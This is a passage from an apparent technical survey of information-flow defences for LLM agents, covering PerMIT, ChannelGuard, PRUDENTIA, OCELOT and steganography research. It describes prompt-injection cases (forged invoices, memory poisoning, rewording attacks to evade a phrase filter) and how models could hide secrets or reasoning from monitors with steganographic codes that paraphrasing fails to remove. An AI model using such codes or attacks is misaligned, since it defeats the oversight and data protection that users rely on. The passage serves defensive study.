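LLMbda can apply the same idea when a program relabels a value. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the program has to endorse the category first.

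Garby and colleagues wrote a function that contains a fixed list of *n* permitted values. It endorses the model's answer and compares the endorsed copy with the list. If the copy matches a permitted value, the function returns the copy. Otherwise, it returns the original answer, which is still untrusted, so the email tool rejects it.

The function has to endorse the answer before checking it against the list, because a check done first would read an untrusted value, and LLMbda ignores an endorsement in a branch that depends on untrusted data. The function must not release the endorsed copy until the comparison has succeeded. The list also has to be part of the function's code. If a program could supply the list while running, it might build one from the email, and *n* would no longer be fixed.

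Garby and colleagues estimate that one such endorsement lets an attacker control at most log₂ *n* bits, but they leave a formal proof to future work. Their existing theorems can't prove this bound, because noninterference only concerns whether two runs agree, while a bit bound requires counting how many different trusted results an attacker can produce.

A proof would probably also give a limit slightly higher than log₂ *n*. An answer outside the list is returned as untrusted, and the program can test for that, so there are *n* + 1 possible outcomes rather than *n*. With a single permitted category, log₂ *n* is zero, yet the sender still decides whether the reply goes out. With eight categories, the limit is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

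Metere counts refusal as an extra outcome in a bound for programs that check a model's tool calls against a list of declared capabilities. With *d* capabilities, each call carries at most log₂(*d* + 1) bits. Eight calls with ten capabilities allow 11⁸ possible sequences, about 214 million, which a computer can check one by one.

### Text that travels alongside the answer

Metere's figure covers only which capability a call uses. The call's arguments, such as the body of an email, can carry far more than three or four bits. A bound is useful only if it covers everything that passes from the untrusted side to the trusted side.

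*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks text as it moves between users, tools, memory and models. A small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares it with 20 known attack phrases on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences, and below 0.42 it lets everything through.

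Hossain and colleagues use the same argument as for a model's answer to prove that the gate's decision reveals at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits about the text. They also state that the forwarded text is a separate channel that can carry more. The gate forwards any attack it lets through in full, so the bound on its decision does not limit what the attack can do.

In their tests, with 30 questions for each condition, the gate reduced the success rate of attacks through the user's prompt from 80% to 3% on one open model and from 77% to 10% on another. It had almost no effect when they reworded the attacks to avoid the listed phrases. The reworded attacks succeeded 63% of the time without the gate and 60% with it on one model, and 57% either way on the other.

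Keeping two sentences also failed when the attack came at the start. Depending on the model, 41% to 77% of the user prompts that the gate shortened were safe. Shortened tool results were safe in every test because the attacks in tool results came at the end.

### When one bit is enough

How much harm an attacker can do with one bit depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose the quarantined model decides whether an email is about travel, and the agent uses the answer to choose a folder. An attacker who controls the answer can send a message to the wrong folder. If the model instead answers "approve" or "reject", and the agent pays a 9,800-euro invoice on "approve", the attacker still controls at most one bit but can use it to make the agent pay.

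This difference becomes clear if we check each possible answer. Neither folder leads to a payment, so no email can cause one. "Approve" always leads to a payment, so the bound on the probability of harm is 100%. The fixed summary templates in the security-log experiment had a similar weakness.

A bit limit offers no useful protection for account numbers. Garby and colleagues note that their bounded function would reject the account numbers and payment amounts that a banking agent most needs to endorse. A developer could require ten digits, which would cap the information at about 33 bits, but a thief needs only one of the ten billion possible numbers. Safety depends on which accounts the program permits, so a list of a thousand suppliers' accounts is safer than a list of two that includes the thief's.

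*Quantification of Integrity*, by Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, names the two kinds of damage. Contamination is how much untrusted information reaches trusted outputs. It mirrors the leakage of secrets and is at most log₂ *n* bits. Program suppression is how much information about the correct output is lost through an attacker's influence or a programming error.

Suppose half of the invoices that reach the firm are genuine, so the correct answer to "approve or reject?" carries one bit of information. If attackers make the model answer "approve" every time, the answer gives the planner no information about which invoices are genuine, so suppression is one bit. Contamination is zero because the answer no longer depends on the emails. Limiting the model to two answers keeps the attackers' sentences from reaching the planner, but the firm still pays every forged invoice.

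## Guarantees relative to values approved one by one

A fixed list of answers doesn't help when the agent needs an account number that nobody listed in advance, but someone can look at the number and approve it. Like any endorsement, this approval breaks noninterference. The system can still guarantee a weaker property, that two runs behave alike if the approver saw the same things and made the same decisions in both.

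### Comparing runs that release the same things

The idea began with secrets. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, have the programmer mark each expression whose value the program may make public. Let *M* and *M*′ be two starting memories with the same public data, and let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be the marked expressions. The program satisfies delimited release if

*e*ᵢ(*M*) = *e*ᵢ(*M*′) for every *i* implies that the runs from *M* and *M*′ look the same to the public.

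For example, a payroll program is allowed to release the average of two salaries. Swapping the salaries changes neither the average nor the output, so the program passes. Another version leaks Alice's salary by overwriting both salaries with hers before releasing their average. If Alice earns 2,000 euros and the other employee earns 3,000, swapping their salaries leaves the original average unchanged but changes the output from 2,000 to 3,000, so this version fails.

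Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, instead follow what an observer can work out as the program runs. Let *K*ᵢ be the set of secrets that are still possible after the first *i* public events. The program satisfies gradual release if

*K*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ₋₁ for every event *i* that is not a marked release.

This property controls where information comes out but not how much. It accepts the dishonest payroll program, because Alice's salary comes out at a marked release. It rejects a program that sets a secret to zero, releases the zero at a marked release, restores the secret and then prints it with an ordinary command. Delimited release accepts that program, because the programmer marked the secret for release. Both properties reduce to noninterference if the program releases nothing.

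The same approach works for integrity if untrusted text replaces the secret and the planner replaces the observer. Each approval then counts as a release, after which the planner may act on the approved value.

### A memory that the planner cannot read

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with long-term memory. It treats everything from tools, web pages and files as untrusted, and it never alters a stored item. The planner sees each untrusted item only as an opaque handle, a name that reveals nothing about the item's content.

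A quarantined model searches the untrusted items. It does this by writing code, because the memory may be too long for a model to read at once, and it must cite the item it took a value from. A failed search returns the same kind of handle as a successful one. Otherwise, an attacker could signal the planner by making searches fail.

The planner has seven memory operations:

| Operation | Effect | What the planner receives |
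|---|---|---|
| Write | Stores a note that the planner wrote | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Looks up an item | The text if it is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the quarantined model search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the quarantined model write a summary in a fixed format | A handle |
| Display | Shows something to the user | An acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Requests approval of an exact value for a named tool | The decision, and the value if approved |
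| Evict | Deletes an item | An acknowledgement |

### A forged account number in memory

Suppose an assistant with this memory reads the thief's email on Monday. The text goes into untrusted memory, and the planner receives a handle. The planner uses *crystallize* to get a summary of the week's invoices. The summary contains the thief's account number, and perhaps the order to skip confirmation, but PerMIT labels the summary untrusted too, so summarizing the email cannot make its content trusted. The planner then uses *write* to note that the invoices have arrived.

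On Thursday the user types "Pay invoice 318". *Recall* returns the planner's own note as text but returns the summary only as a handle. In the Bedrock demonstration, a poisoned summary went straight into the assistant's instructions, but here the planner still hasn't read the summary. The planner can use *display* to show it to the user.

The planner next uses *fill* to find the amount and the account number, and passes both handles to the payment tool. A handle in a tool call always triggers *confirm*. The approver sees each value in full, along with the tool's name, the user's request and the value's source.

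If the approver rejects the account number, the payment doesn't go ahead. If the approver accepts it, PerMIT makes a trusted copy for use with the payment tool and leaves the original untrusted. The planner can *recall* that copy next month and pay the same account without asking again, unless it has deleted the copy with *evict*.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, the poisoned value is an instruction to forward the user's files, and it appears where a dentist's phone number should be. Most people would reject it. The thief's account number is harder to reject because the approver expects to see an account number.

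### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem, action integrity, concerns the values that reach sensitive tools, such as those for sending money or email. Each value must be one that the user typed or one that the user approved, character for character, for that tool. This holds for any attack and for any behaviour of the planner and the quarantined model. It rests on four assumptions:

- An item's label depends only on where the item came from.
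- Stored items never change.
- The approver sees exactly what the tool will receive.
- A user who accepts a value intends that tool to use it.

An approval covers one value for one tool, not a whole transaction. Suppose the user approves a payment of 9,800 euros to a trusted builder and, a week later, approves a new account for a 40-euro bill. The planner may then send 9,800 euros to the new account without asking, because the user has approved both values for the payment tool. The theorem also doesn't cover the decision to call a tool, so a sensitive tool that takes no arguments needs a separate check.

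Other designs use narrower approvals. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a person's permission to send out sensitive data covers one exact message to one recipient and expires after a single use. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* likewise ties each authorization to one concrete action. Single-use approvals would prevent the 9,800-euro payment, but users would have to answer more requests.

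The second theorem, reasoning integrity, compares two runs *ρ* and *ρ*′. The display transcript DT records everything untrusted that the approver saw, including previews, and every decision. Beh is the planner's behaviour, meaning its memory operations, its tool calls and its replies. The theorem is that

DT(*ρ*) = DT(*ρ*′) implies Beh(*ρ*) = Beh(*ρ*′).

The two runs must start from the same trusted state, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule, but their untrusted data can differ in any way. Suppose two emails give the same amount and account, but one adds "pay without waiting for confirmation". If that sentence never appears on the approver's screen and the approver makes the same decisions, the planner does the same thing in both runs. If the emails give different account numbers, the transcripts differ and the theorem allows different payments.

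The proof compares the two runs step by step. If the planner has received the same replies in both runs, it chooses the same next operation. Most operations return an acknowledgement, a handle whose name depends only on earlier operations, or trusted text that is the same in both runs. Untrusted text can reach the planner only through an approval, and equal transcripts mean the approver saw the same text and gave the same answer in both runs.

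The transcript has to include rejections. Otherwise, a run in which the user rejected a value and later approved it could have the same transcript as one in which the user approved it immediately, even though the planner behaved differently in the meantime.

The theorem also makes the transcript useful for investigating an attack, because if hostile text changed what the planner did, some difference must appear in the transcript. The theorem doesn't cover timing, or cases where something on the screen influences what the user types next.

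The planner can also request approval to read a text rather than to pass it to a tool. Approving this is much riskier than approving an account number, because an approved summary can influence the planner's later decisions in many ways, and the planner may put the summary's words into a web search without asking again.

Jiang and colleagues proved both theorems in Lean for a single user's memory and for runs of any length. They have only hand proofs for the cases where the planner applies a tool to a whole batch of items and where approvals are pooled across users.

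The Lean proofs concern a model of the system, and a deployed program can differ from its model. Jiang and colleagues found an example in another defence they tested, which was supposed to block outgoing email after the agent read untrusted data. Its email search recorded the untrusted read in one part of the program, but the email tool checked another part. In each of two configurations, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded, and all four successful runs showed this inconsistency.

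### A model as the approver

A language model can make the decision in place of the user. Reasoning integrity still holds, because it doesn't assume that the decisions are good. Action integrity assumes that an acceptance expresses what the user wants, and a model's acceptance may not. Without that assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the user typed each value or the model accepted it for that tool. The payment's safety then depends on a single judgment by a model that has to read the attacker's text, and no theorem covers that judgment.

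This judgment is easier than judging a whole email, as a filter does. The approving model, which Jiang and colleagues call the verifier, receives one value next to the user's request, where an order to forward files looks out of place. But a forged account number looks the same as a genuine one. Fei and colleagues proved a bound for systems that judge by text alone, and it applies to the verifier too.

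Jiang and colleagues tested verifiers on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark by Debeshee Das and colleagues. The attacker emails the user, and the agent stores the email's text in memory. When the user mentions a sensitive topic, such as health or taxes, in a later session, the stored text is meant to make the agent email the user's message to the attacker.

The PerMIT test placed the hostile email directly in untrusted memory. It then ran the agent and separately tried to pass the attacker's address from memory to the email tool. The planners were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4, and each range below covers all four.

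| Approver | Successful attacks | Harmless requests rejected | Average score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0–10% | 0% | 89–97% |
| Always decides correctly | 0% | 0% | 89–97% |
| The planner's own model | 0% | 9–14% | 83–93% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 17–26% | 78–87% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0% | 8–32% | 71–84% |

Approval made the agents far more useful than strict labels did. One of the benchmark's policies blocks outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted data. Under this policy, agents with an ordinary searchable memory scored only 47% to 67% on harmless tasks.

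The zeros for the three model verifiers are weak evidence. In the first row, where the approver accepted everything, no attacks succeeded with two of the planners, and 10% succeeded with each of the other two. The quarantined model had often returned a harmless value or refused to process the hostile text, so the approver had little to stop. With 20 attacks per planner, the benchmark's usual number, four attacks got through the approver that accepted everything. A verifier that stopped all four could have a true miss rate of up to 53%.

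The benchmark creates its attacks with an evolutionary search, in which a model rewrites hostile emails and keeps the versions that work best against a given memory and defence. Jiang and colleagues also did not run this search against their verifiers, which they list as an open problem. Anyone can download the two Qwen models, so an attacker could practise on them in private. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks failed.

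### Pooling approvals across users

PerMIT can also share approvals among users. Once ten different users have approved an item for a tool, later users of that tool can use the item without approving it themselves. A single rejection suspends this process and opens a vote among up to 31 of the next users who need the item. Twenty acceptances clear the item, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared memory.

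Let *q* be the lowest probability that an honest reviewer catches a poisoned item. Suppose the attacker controls two of the users, one of whom can vote. The poisoned item can then become shared in two ways. Eight honest reviewers may all miss it, or someone may reject it and at least 19 of the 30 honest voters may then accept it. So

Pr(the item becomes shared) ≤ (1 − *q*)⁸ + Pr[Bin(30, 1 − *q*) ≥ 19],

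where Bin(30, 1 − *q*) is the number of misses in 30 independent trials. For *q* = 0.6, this is 0.07% + 0.83%, or about 0.9%. Requiring more than ten approvals would lower only the first term.

The proof assumes that each honest reviewer catches the poison with probability at least *q*, even when all the earlier reviewers have missed it. The chance that eight honest reviewers in a row miss it is a product of eight conditional probabilities, each at most 1 − *q*, so it is at most (1 − *q*)⁸ even if the reviewers are not independent.

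Reviewers built on the same model could easily fail this condition. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of poisoned items every time and never recognizes the other 40%. Its average catch rate is 60%, but if one copy misses an item, every other copy will too. The chance that all eight copies miss a poisoned item is then 40%, rather than the 0.07% it would be if their misses were independent, and those items never trigger a vote.

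Copies of a model won't always agree, since they sample their answers at random and see different users' requests. But in a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated votes, a correlation of only 0.1 between any two reviewers raises the chance of eight misses to 0.8%, about 12 times the figure for independent reviewers. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 13%. An attacker can raise the chance further by searching for a text that the model reliably accepts, which pushes *q* towards zero for every copy at once.

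Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models for this reason. They simulated five billion attempts to get a poisoned item shared, and the success rate stayed below the bound. However, the researchers set the rates at which the simulated reviewers caught poison, so the simulation tests the voting rules, not whether real models reach those rates.

They also ran communities of 12 to 90 real agents on customer-service tasks for a telephone company. Each community used a single model family for all its work, including the reviews. None of the 12 hostile items they submitted became shared. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 22%. The experiment also didn't measure how often the reviewers made the same mistake.

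With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90 agents, the shared memory raised the average score of new agents from 65% to 80%. A shared memory without the approval process raised it to 88%, so the extra security probably lowers scores.

### Asking people less often

Unlike a model that judges by text alone, a person can phone the supplier and ask whether the account has changed, but few people will do so for every request. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a person who approves every request is right 99.9% of the time and gets almost no feedback that would encourage more care.

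This problem is called approval fatigue, and PerMIT's theorems assume it does not occur. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people may not read everything they see, especially when one screen shows a batch of values. Across six sets of harmless test tasks, PerMIT made roughly one approval request per task. In a simulation with 120 users, pooling reduced the approvals each user had to give by 38%. Jiang and colleagues leave measuring people's actual effort to later work.

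In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of requests by changing how the agent plans. They point out that earlier tests of label-based defences unfairly compared a protected agent, which was stopped whenever it broke the policy, with an unprotected agent that never had to ask anyone. Many real products, however, ask the user before any consequential action.

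They therefore count approvals. Let *v*ᵢ be the number of tool calls in task *i* that break the policy and so need a person's approval. For *n* tasks, the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

TCR@*k* = (1/*n*) × (number of completed tasks with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*).

Labels improve security and also reduce how often the user must approve calls, because the agent has to ask only about calls that fail the label checks. On AgentDojo, even simple label checks cut requests by a factor of up to 1.5 compared with asking before every consequential call, without reducing task completion.

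The PRUDENTIA agent extends FIDES by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid calls that would need approval. It also requires the planner to explain why it needs the contents of an untrusted variable before opening it, and to list the calls it expects to make afterwards. The planner can then ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the conversation trusted.

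Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the planner simply reads the email, but only has to give one approval if they endorse the email first.

PRUDENTIA made up to 1.9 times fewer approval requests than FIDES on AgentDojo, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. It needed no approvals on WASP, a second benchmark, where no task requires the agent to choose its actions based on untrusted data. The counts cover tasks completed without an attack and assume the user would approve every request.

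Endorsing the whole email also gives its sender more power. If the thief has added an eleventh job at the bottom, such as a transfer to a new account, a user who skims the list and endorses the email has approved the transfer too. With separate approvals, the user would have received a request for the transfer alone. PerMIT's approvals are narrower, since accepting an account number for the payment tool doesn't let the planner follow the rest of the email.

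Kolluri and colleagues rejected a similar shortcut for secrets. They argue that whether an agent should release private information depends on the situation, so the user should approve each call that would send it out. The same argument applies to payments, because a user can't properly judge an account number without knowing who is being paid and how much.

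## Secrets hidden in text that a model writes

A user who approves an outgoing email can judge only what they can see in it. Suppose the assistant has read the firm's bank balance and then writes to a supplier about a late payment. The user checks that the email doesn't mention the balance and sends it. The situation is similar when a model removes secrets from a text or writes a summary that leaves them out. In each case, a model that has read a secret writes text for outsiders, and a person or program relabels that text as public.

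Relabelling the text declassifies it, so the theorems about labels and the proof that endorsement cannot leak secrets no longer protect the balance. The balance is then safe only if the text doesn't contain it.

### Plain meaning and secret codes

One way the email could give the balance away is by saying that the firm "could comfortably pay several bills of this size". The sentence contains no figure, but anyone who understands it learns something about the balance. This is semantic laundering, except that a secret, rather than an attacker's instruction, survives the rewriting.

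The model might also open the email with one greeting if the balance is above 10,000 euros and another if it is below. This is steganography, hiding a message in innocent-looking text so that only a reader who knows the code can recover it. A careful user might notice the sentence about several bills, but would have no reason to question a greeting.

The thief could supply the code in an injected instruction, and would then know how to read the reply. Researchers also worry that models could learn codes in training and use them to hide their reasoning from monitors.

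### The entropy limit

Let *M* be the secret and *X* the text, with tokens *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. The text cannot carry more information about the secret than it contains in total:

I(*M*; *X*) ≤ H(*X*) = Σ H(*X*ᵢ | *X*₁, …, *X*ᵢ₋₁).

H(*X*) is the entropy of the text for a reader who doesn't know the secret, and each term of the sum is the uncertainty about the next token given the tokens before it. A text of 200 tokens averaging 2 bits each can carry at most 400 bits, or 50 bytes. The log₂ *n* limit on a choice among *n* answers follows from the same inequality.

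Fifty bytes can hold most of the secrets that matter here, though not a document. A balance below 131,072 euros takes 17 bits, and three 128-bit encryption keys would fit.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured the entropy of two models with about 7 billion parameters each as they answered ordinary instructions. The entropy was 0.82 bits per token for a Mistral model and 1.56 for Qwen2, so 200 tokens could carry about 164 bits with Mistral and 312 with Qwen2. Their hiding scheme used 98% and 99% of the available entropy, respectively. At that rate, the balance would fit in about 22 tokens of Mistral's text, or one sentence.

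These figures assume that the sender wants the text to look like the model's normal output. A sender who doesn't mind strange text can hide more by choosing unlikely words. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the limit is 15 bits per token, but text that reached it would be gibberish.

### Why inspection cannot certify a text as clean

Let *P*_T be the probability distribution of a model's ordinary texts, and *P*_S the distribution of texts with hidden messages. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, give the strictest definition of security, which is

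D_KL(*P*_S ‖ *P*_T) = Σ *P*_S(*x*) log(*P*_S(*x*) / *P*_T(*x*)) = 0.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Their total variation distance is then also zero, so the bound that Fei and colleagues proved for forged notices applies in its most extreme form. Any inspector who sees only the text must flag clean texts exactly as often as texts with hidden messages, and can stop every hidden message only by rejecting every text.

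Practical schemes meet a slightly weaker standard. For every inspector *A* that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr(*A* flags a text with a message) − Pr(*A* flags an ordinary text)| ≤ negl(*λ*),

where *λ* is a security parameter, such as the length of a key, and negl(*λ*) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *λ*.

Pang and Bai's scheme replaces the random numbers that normally pick each token with numbers generated from a secret key that the sender and the reader share. For each token, the program uses these numbers to make many draws from the model's probabilities, and the hidden message determines which draw it outputs. Every draw is an ordinary sample from the model, so the chosen one is too. The only difference from normal output is that the numbers are pseudorandom, which no efficient inspector can detect if the generator is secure. A detector that Pang and Bai trained on text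 with and without hidden messages scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

The guarantee requires several conditions:

- The inspector does not have the key.
- The sender controls the random choice of tokens.
- The reader can compute the same token probabilities, which takes the same model and the same prompt.
- The text arrives unchanged, and the reader splits it into the same tokens.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Feng and colleagues point out that "mistrust" can be split into one token or two, and a reader who chooses the wrong split loses the rest of the message.

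A redactor would rarely meet all these conditions. Its prompt contains the secret, so an outsider cannot reproduce its token probabilities. The software that runs the model also controls the random numbers, and an attacker who injects an instruction can only ask the model to choose words according to a code. There is no proof that the resulting text looks normal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as nascent in current models, though newer models may be better at it.

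The theorem shows that no test of the text alone can certify every text as clean, because the same words could come from a sender with a hidden message or from one without. It doesn't show that redactors hide messages. Inspection can still justify blocking a text. In Agent libOS, for example, Zhang lets a classifier veto a release or refer it to a person, but not approve it.

### Defining steganography by what the reader gains

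Older definitions of steganography compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent ones. Nobody has such a distribution for a language model's reasoning, because reasoning varies from model to model. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much a text helps a receiver who knows the code with how much it helps a sentinel who has similar abilities but doesn't know the code.

Both readers answer a question whose correct answer is *Y*, using some background *X* and, in one condition, the text *Z*. Write *U* for the best average score a reader can reach. The information that the receiver can use is

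*I*_rec = *U*_rec(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*_rec(*Y* | *X*),

and *I*_sen is the same for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*_rec − *I*_sen.

Suppose the question is whether the firm's balance is above 10,000 euros, and both readers are right half the time without the email. If the email raises the receiver's accuracy to 90% and the sentinel's to 60%, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points.

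The gap measures how useful the hidden information is for answering a particular question, unlike entropy, which measures how much information there is. One hidden bit that answers the question produces a large gap, while a long hidden message about something else produces none, so an auditor has to know which secret to ask about.

The definition also separates steganography from laundering. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. In the training data, nationality determined the loan decision. The trained model predicted the decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy, but so did the original model, which had not learned the code. The gap was not positive, because any capable reader can recognize tone.

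A gap of zero is therefore not enough for a redactor. A laundered secret has no gap because everyone can read it, so *I*_sen must also be small. Testing a redactor also requires a receiver. An auditor can test a model that hides its own reasoning, because the same model is both writer and receiver, but when a thief reads the email, the firm has no copy of the receiver to test with.

### What paraphrasing removes

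Paraphrasing can defend against hidden codes without anyone having to find them. A second model, which has not read the secret, rewrites the text before anyone outside receives it. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt studied this defence in 2023. Because the text no longer arrives unchanged, paraphrasing should defeat schemes that depend on exact tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the new text cannot contain more information about the secret than the original did, but the inequality doesn't determine how much is lost.

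Anwar and colleagues measured the loss for six simple codes. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write loan summaries that encoded nationality and to predict the loan decision from them. Two codes were structural and used the formatting. Two were syntactic and used the wording or grammar, while the last two used the meaning of the summary. A mild paraphraser kept the structure and details of each summary, and an aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible code while keeping the meaning. The table gives the decoder's accuracy, where 50% is chance:

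| Where the code is | Kind | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | Structural | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | Structural | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | Syntactic | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Syntactic | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raises | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 95% |
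| Favourable or unfavourable reading of facts | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one code. The aggressive one disrupted all four structural and syntactic codes but hardly affected the two that hide the message in the text's meaning. A better prompt would not fix this, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves any message that is part of it.

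Some of the disrupted codes still leaked information. An accuracy of 38% on a yes-or-no question becomes 62% for a reader who knows to reverse the answers. The 74% accuracy for list styles is also dangerous if the secret stays the same across texts. With eleven separately paraphrased texts and independent errors, a majority vote would be right 96% of the time.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the summaries. A model that compared the originals with the paraphrases flagged 16% of its paraphrases for losing or changing important content, compared with 3% for the mild version. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

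These codes are artificial, since the researchers chose them and trained the model on examples. Codes that a model develops by itself might be messier and easier to disrupt, or might combine several kinds. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

Another approach is to train the paraphraser to expose a code. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for making coded reasoning about coin flips equally useful to the receiver and the sentinel. The model translated the code words into plain language, which nearly eliminated the gap in usefulness between the two. An inspector could then see the secret and block the text, but the paraphraser had trained on that code and might not expose another.

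### Bits leaked per query

An outside attacker who can ask repeated questions can learn a secret over several replies. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a lower limit on the number of questions needed. Suppose the secret has *K* equally likely values and the attacker wants to be wrong with probability at most *ε*. Let *I* be the most information about the secret, in bits, that one reply can carry on average, whatever the attacker already knows.

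After *N* replies, the attacker has at most *NI* bits, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information available, gives

*ε* ≥ 1 − (*NI* + 1) / log₂ *K*,

and therefore

*N* ≥ ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For a four-digit PIN, *K* is 10,000. To guess the PIN correctly 90% of the time, an attacker needs at least 11 replies at 1 bit each, or about 1,100 at 0.01 bits each. If a reply is free text that could carry 164 bits, the formula does not rule out success after one question, so the limit is useful only when something else keeps *I* small.

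Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, *N* ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*, but it does not hold for every secret. One truthful yes-or-no reply carries 1 bit and can reveal a yes-or-no secret, but the formula would require seven replies for 99% certainty.

Both formulas predict that halving the leak doubles the number of queries, which gives a line with slope −1 on a graph of log *N* against log *I*. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this prediction on seven models with attacks that extracted hidden instructions, obtained harmful answers or recovered text that a model had been trained to forget. The slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that did not, since the latter made little use of what the replies revealed.

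Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding the token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. An agent that shares its reasoning or logs with outsiders can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, even if its final answers stay the same.

The fit supports the inverse relation but does not establish how many queries are safe. The experiments estimated information about whether an attack succeeds, not about a secret's value. The estimates are also lower bounds, so the true leak may be larger and an attacker might need fewer queries than estimated.

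### Charging a model's redactions to a budget

Searching for exact copies of a secret is a poor way to measure a redactor's leaks. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that such searches miss text that preserves enough of the secret's meaning for an attacker to use. The paper also counts tool arguments and quoted evidence as outputs, since outsiders may see those too.

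*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) limits the total leak without relying on the redacting model to enforce the limit. The model marks sensitive parts of an outgoing message and proposes whether to leave each one unchanged, make it less specific, replace it with a fixed template, black it out or delete it. Paraphrasing is not an option because, Xie and Li argue, a paraphrase that keeps what the task needs also keeps the leak.

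An ordinary program then checks the proposal and assigns it a number of bits. This number is meant to be at least as large as the min-entropy leakage (Smith's measure of how much easier the secret becomes to guess) for the exact version released. The program scales the number up for less trusted recipients and blocks any release that would take the total above the budget *B*. With a budget of 4 bits, a correct guess should become at most 2⁴ = 16 times as likely.

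Xie and Li prove that the recorded leakage estimates never exceed the budget, whatever the redacting model does. They cannot prove that these estimates are at least as large as the real leak, because the estimates come from having two other models try to guess the secrets. When Xie and Li repeated the test with two stronger models, the estimate was at least as large as the measured leak in 92% of releases, short of the 95% target. An extra safety margin raised this to 95%.

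On OCELOT's own benchmark, agents with OCELOT completed 91% of tasks and leaked an average of 0.31 bits per task, while agents with CaMeL completed 62% and leaked 0.52 bits. The benchmark favours OCELOT because it follows the same rules that OCELOT uses to recognize secrets. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labelled separately, agents with OCELOT completed 85% and leaked 0.61 bits.

The budget limits only the leaks that the system detects, so a hidden code could get around it. In Xie and Li's example of booking a flight, a search request uses none of the budget because neither the model nor the program's rules detect anything sensitive in it. If an agent encoded the user's date of birth in the wording of that request, it would presumably still use none. The entropy limit covers all leaks, including undetected ones.

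### Controlling where a released text goes

Suppose a redactor does its job well and releases only what the recipient needs. The recipient's agent might still store the text, log it or forward it to someone who should not have it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, attach a contract to each release:

*c* = (*p*, *r*, *F*, *ℓ*, *φ*, *μ*).

The contract states the purpose (*p*), the recipient (*r*), the permitted fields (*F*), the lifetime (*ℓ*), the permitted onward destinations (*φ*) and whether an agent may store the text in memory (*μ*). For example, if one agent schedules a meeting for another, the contract may permit a single free time, for one turn, with no forwarding. The user's medical reason for being busy is not a permitted field.

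The application supplies a short list of possible messages. MNC discards those that break the contract or lack information the task needs, then sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. A program checks the contract whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the message. Anything derived from the message must have a contract at least as strict as the original.

In a test to separate the effect of the contract from that of the wording, MNC and a redactor without contracts released the same text. The redactor allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses, while MNC allowed 0.4% and still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages. The redactor's result is almost inevitable, since a redactor that only rewrites text cannot stop anyone from forwarding it. An ordinary access monitor allowed 0.8%, so most of the improvement comes from having a monitor at all.

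The monitor did much less to limit what the text itself revealed. In 600 runs with three small models, the researchers measured how much better an attacker could guess a secret after reading the agents' internal messages as well as the final output. The improvement was 33 percentage points when agents shared everything, 6 with the redactor and 3.5 with MNC. It was also 3.5 when agents could send only short receipts without contracts, so most of the privacy seems to come from the short messages.

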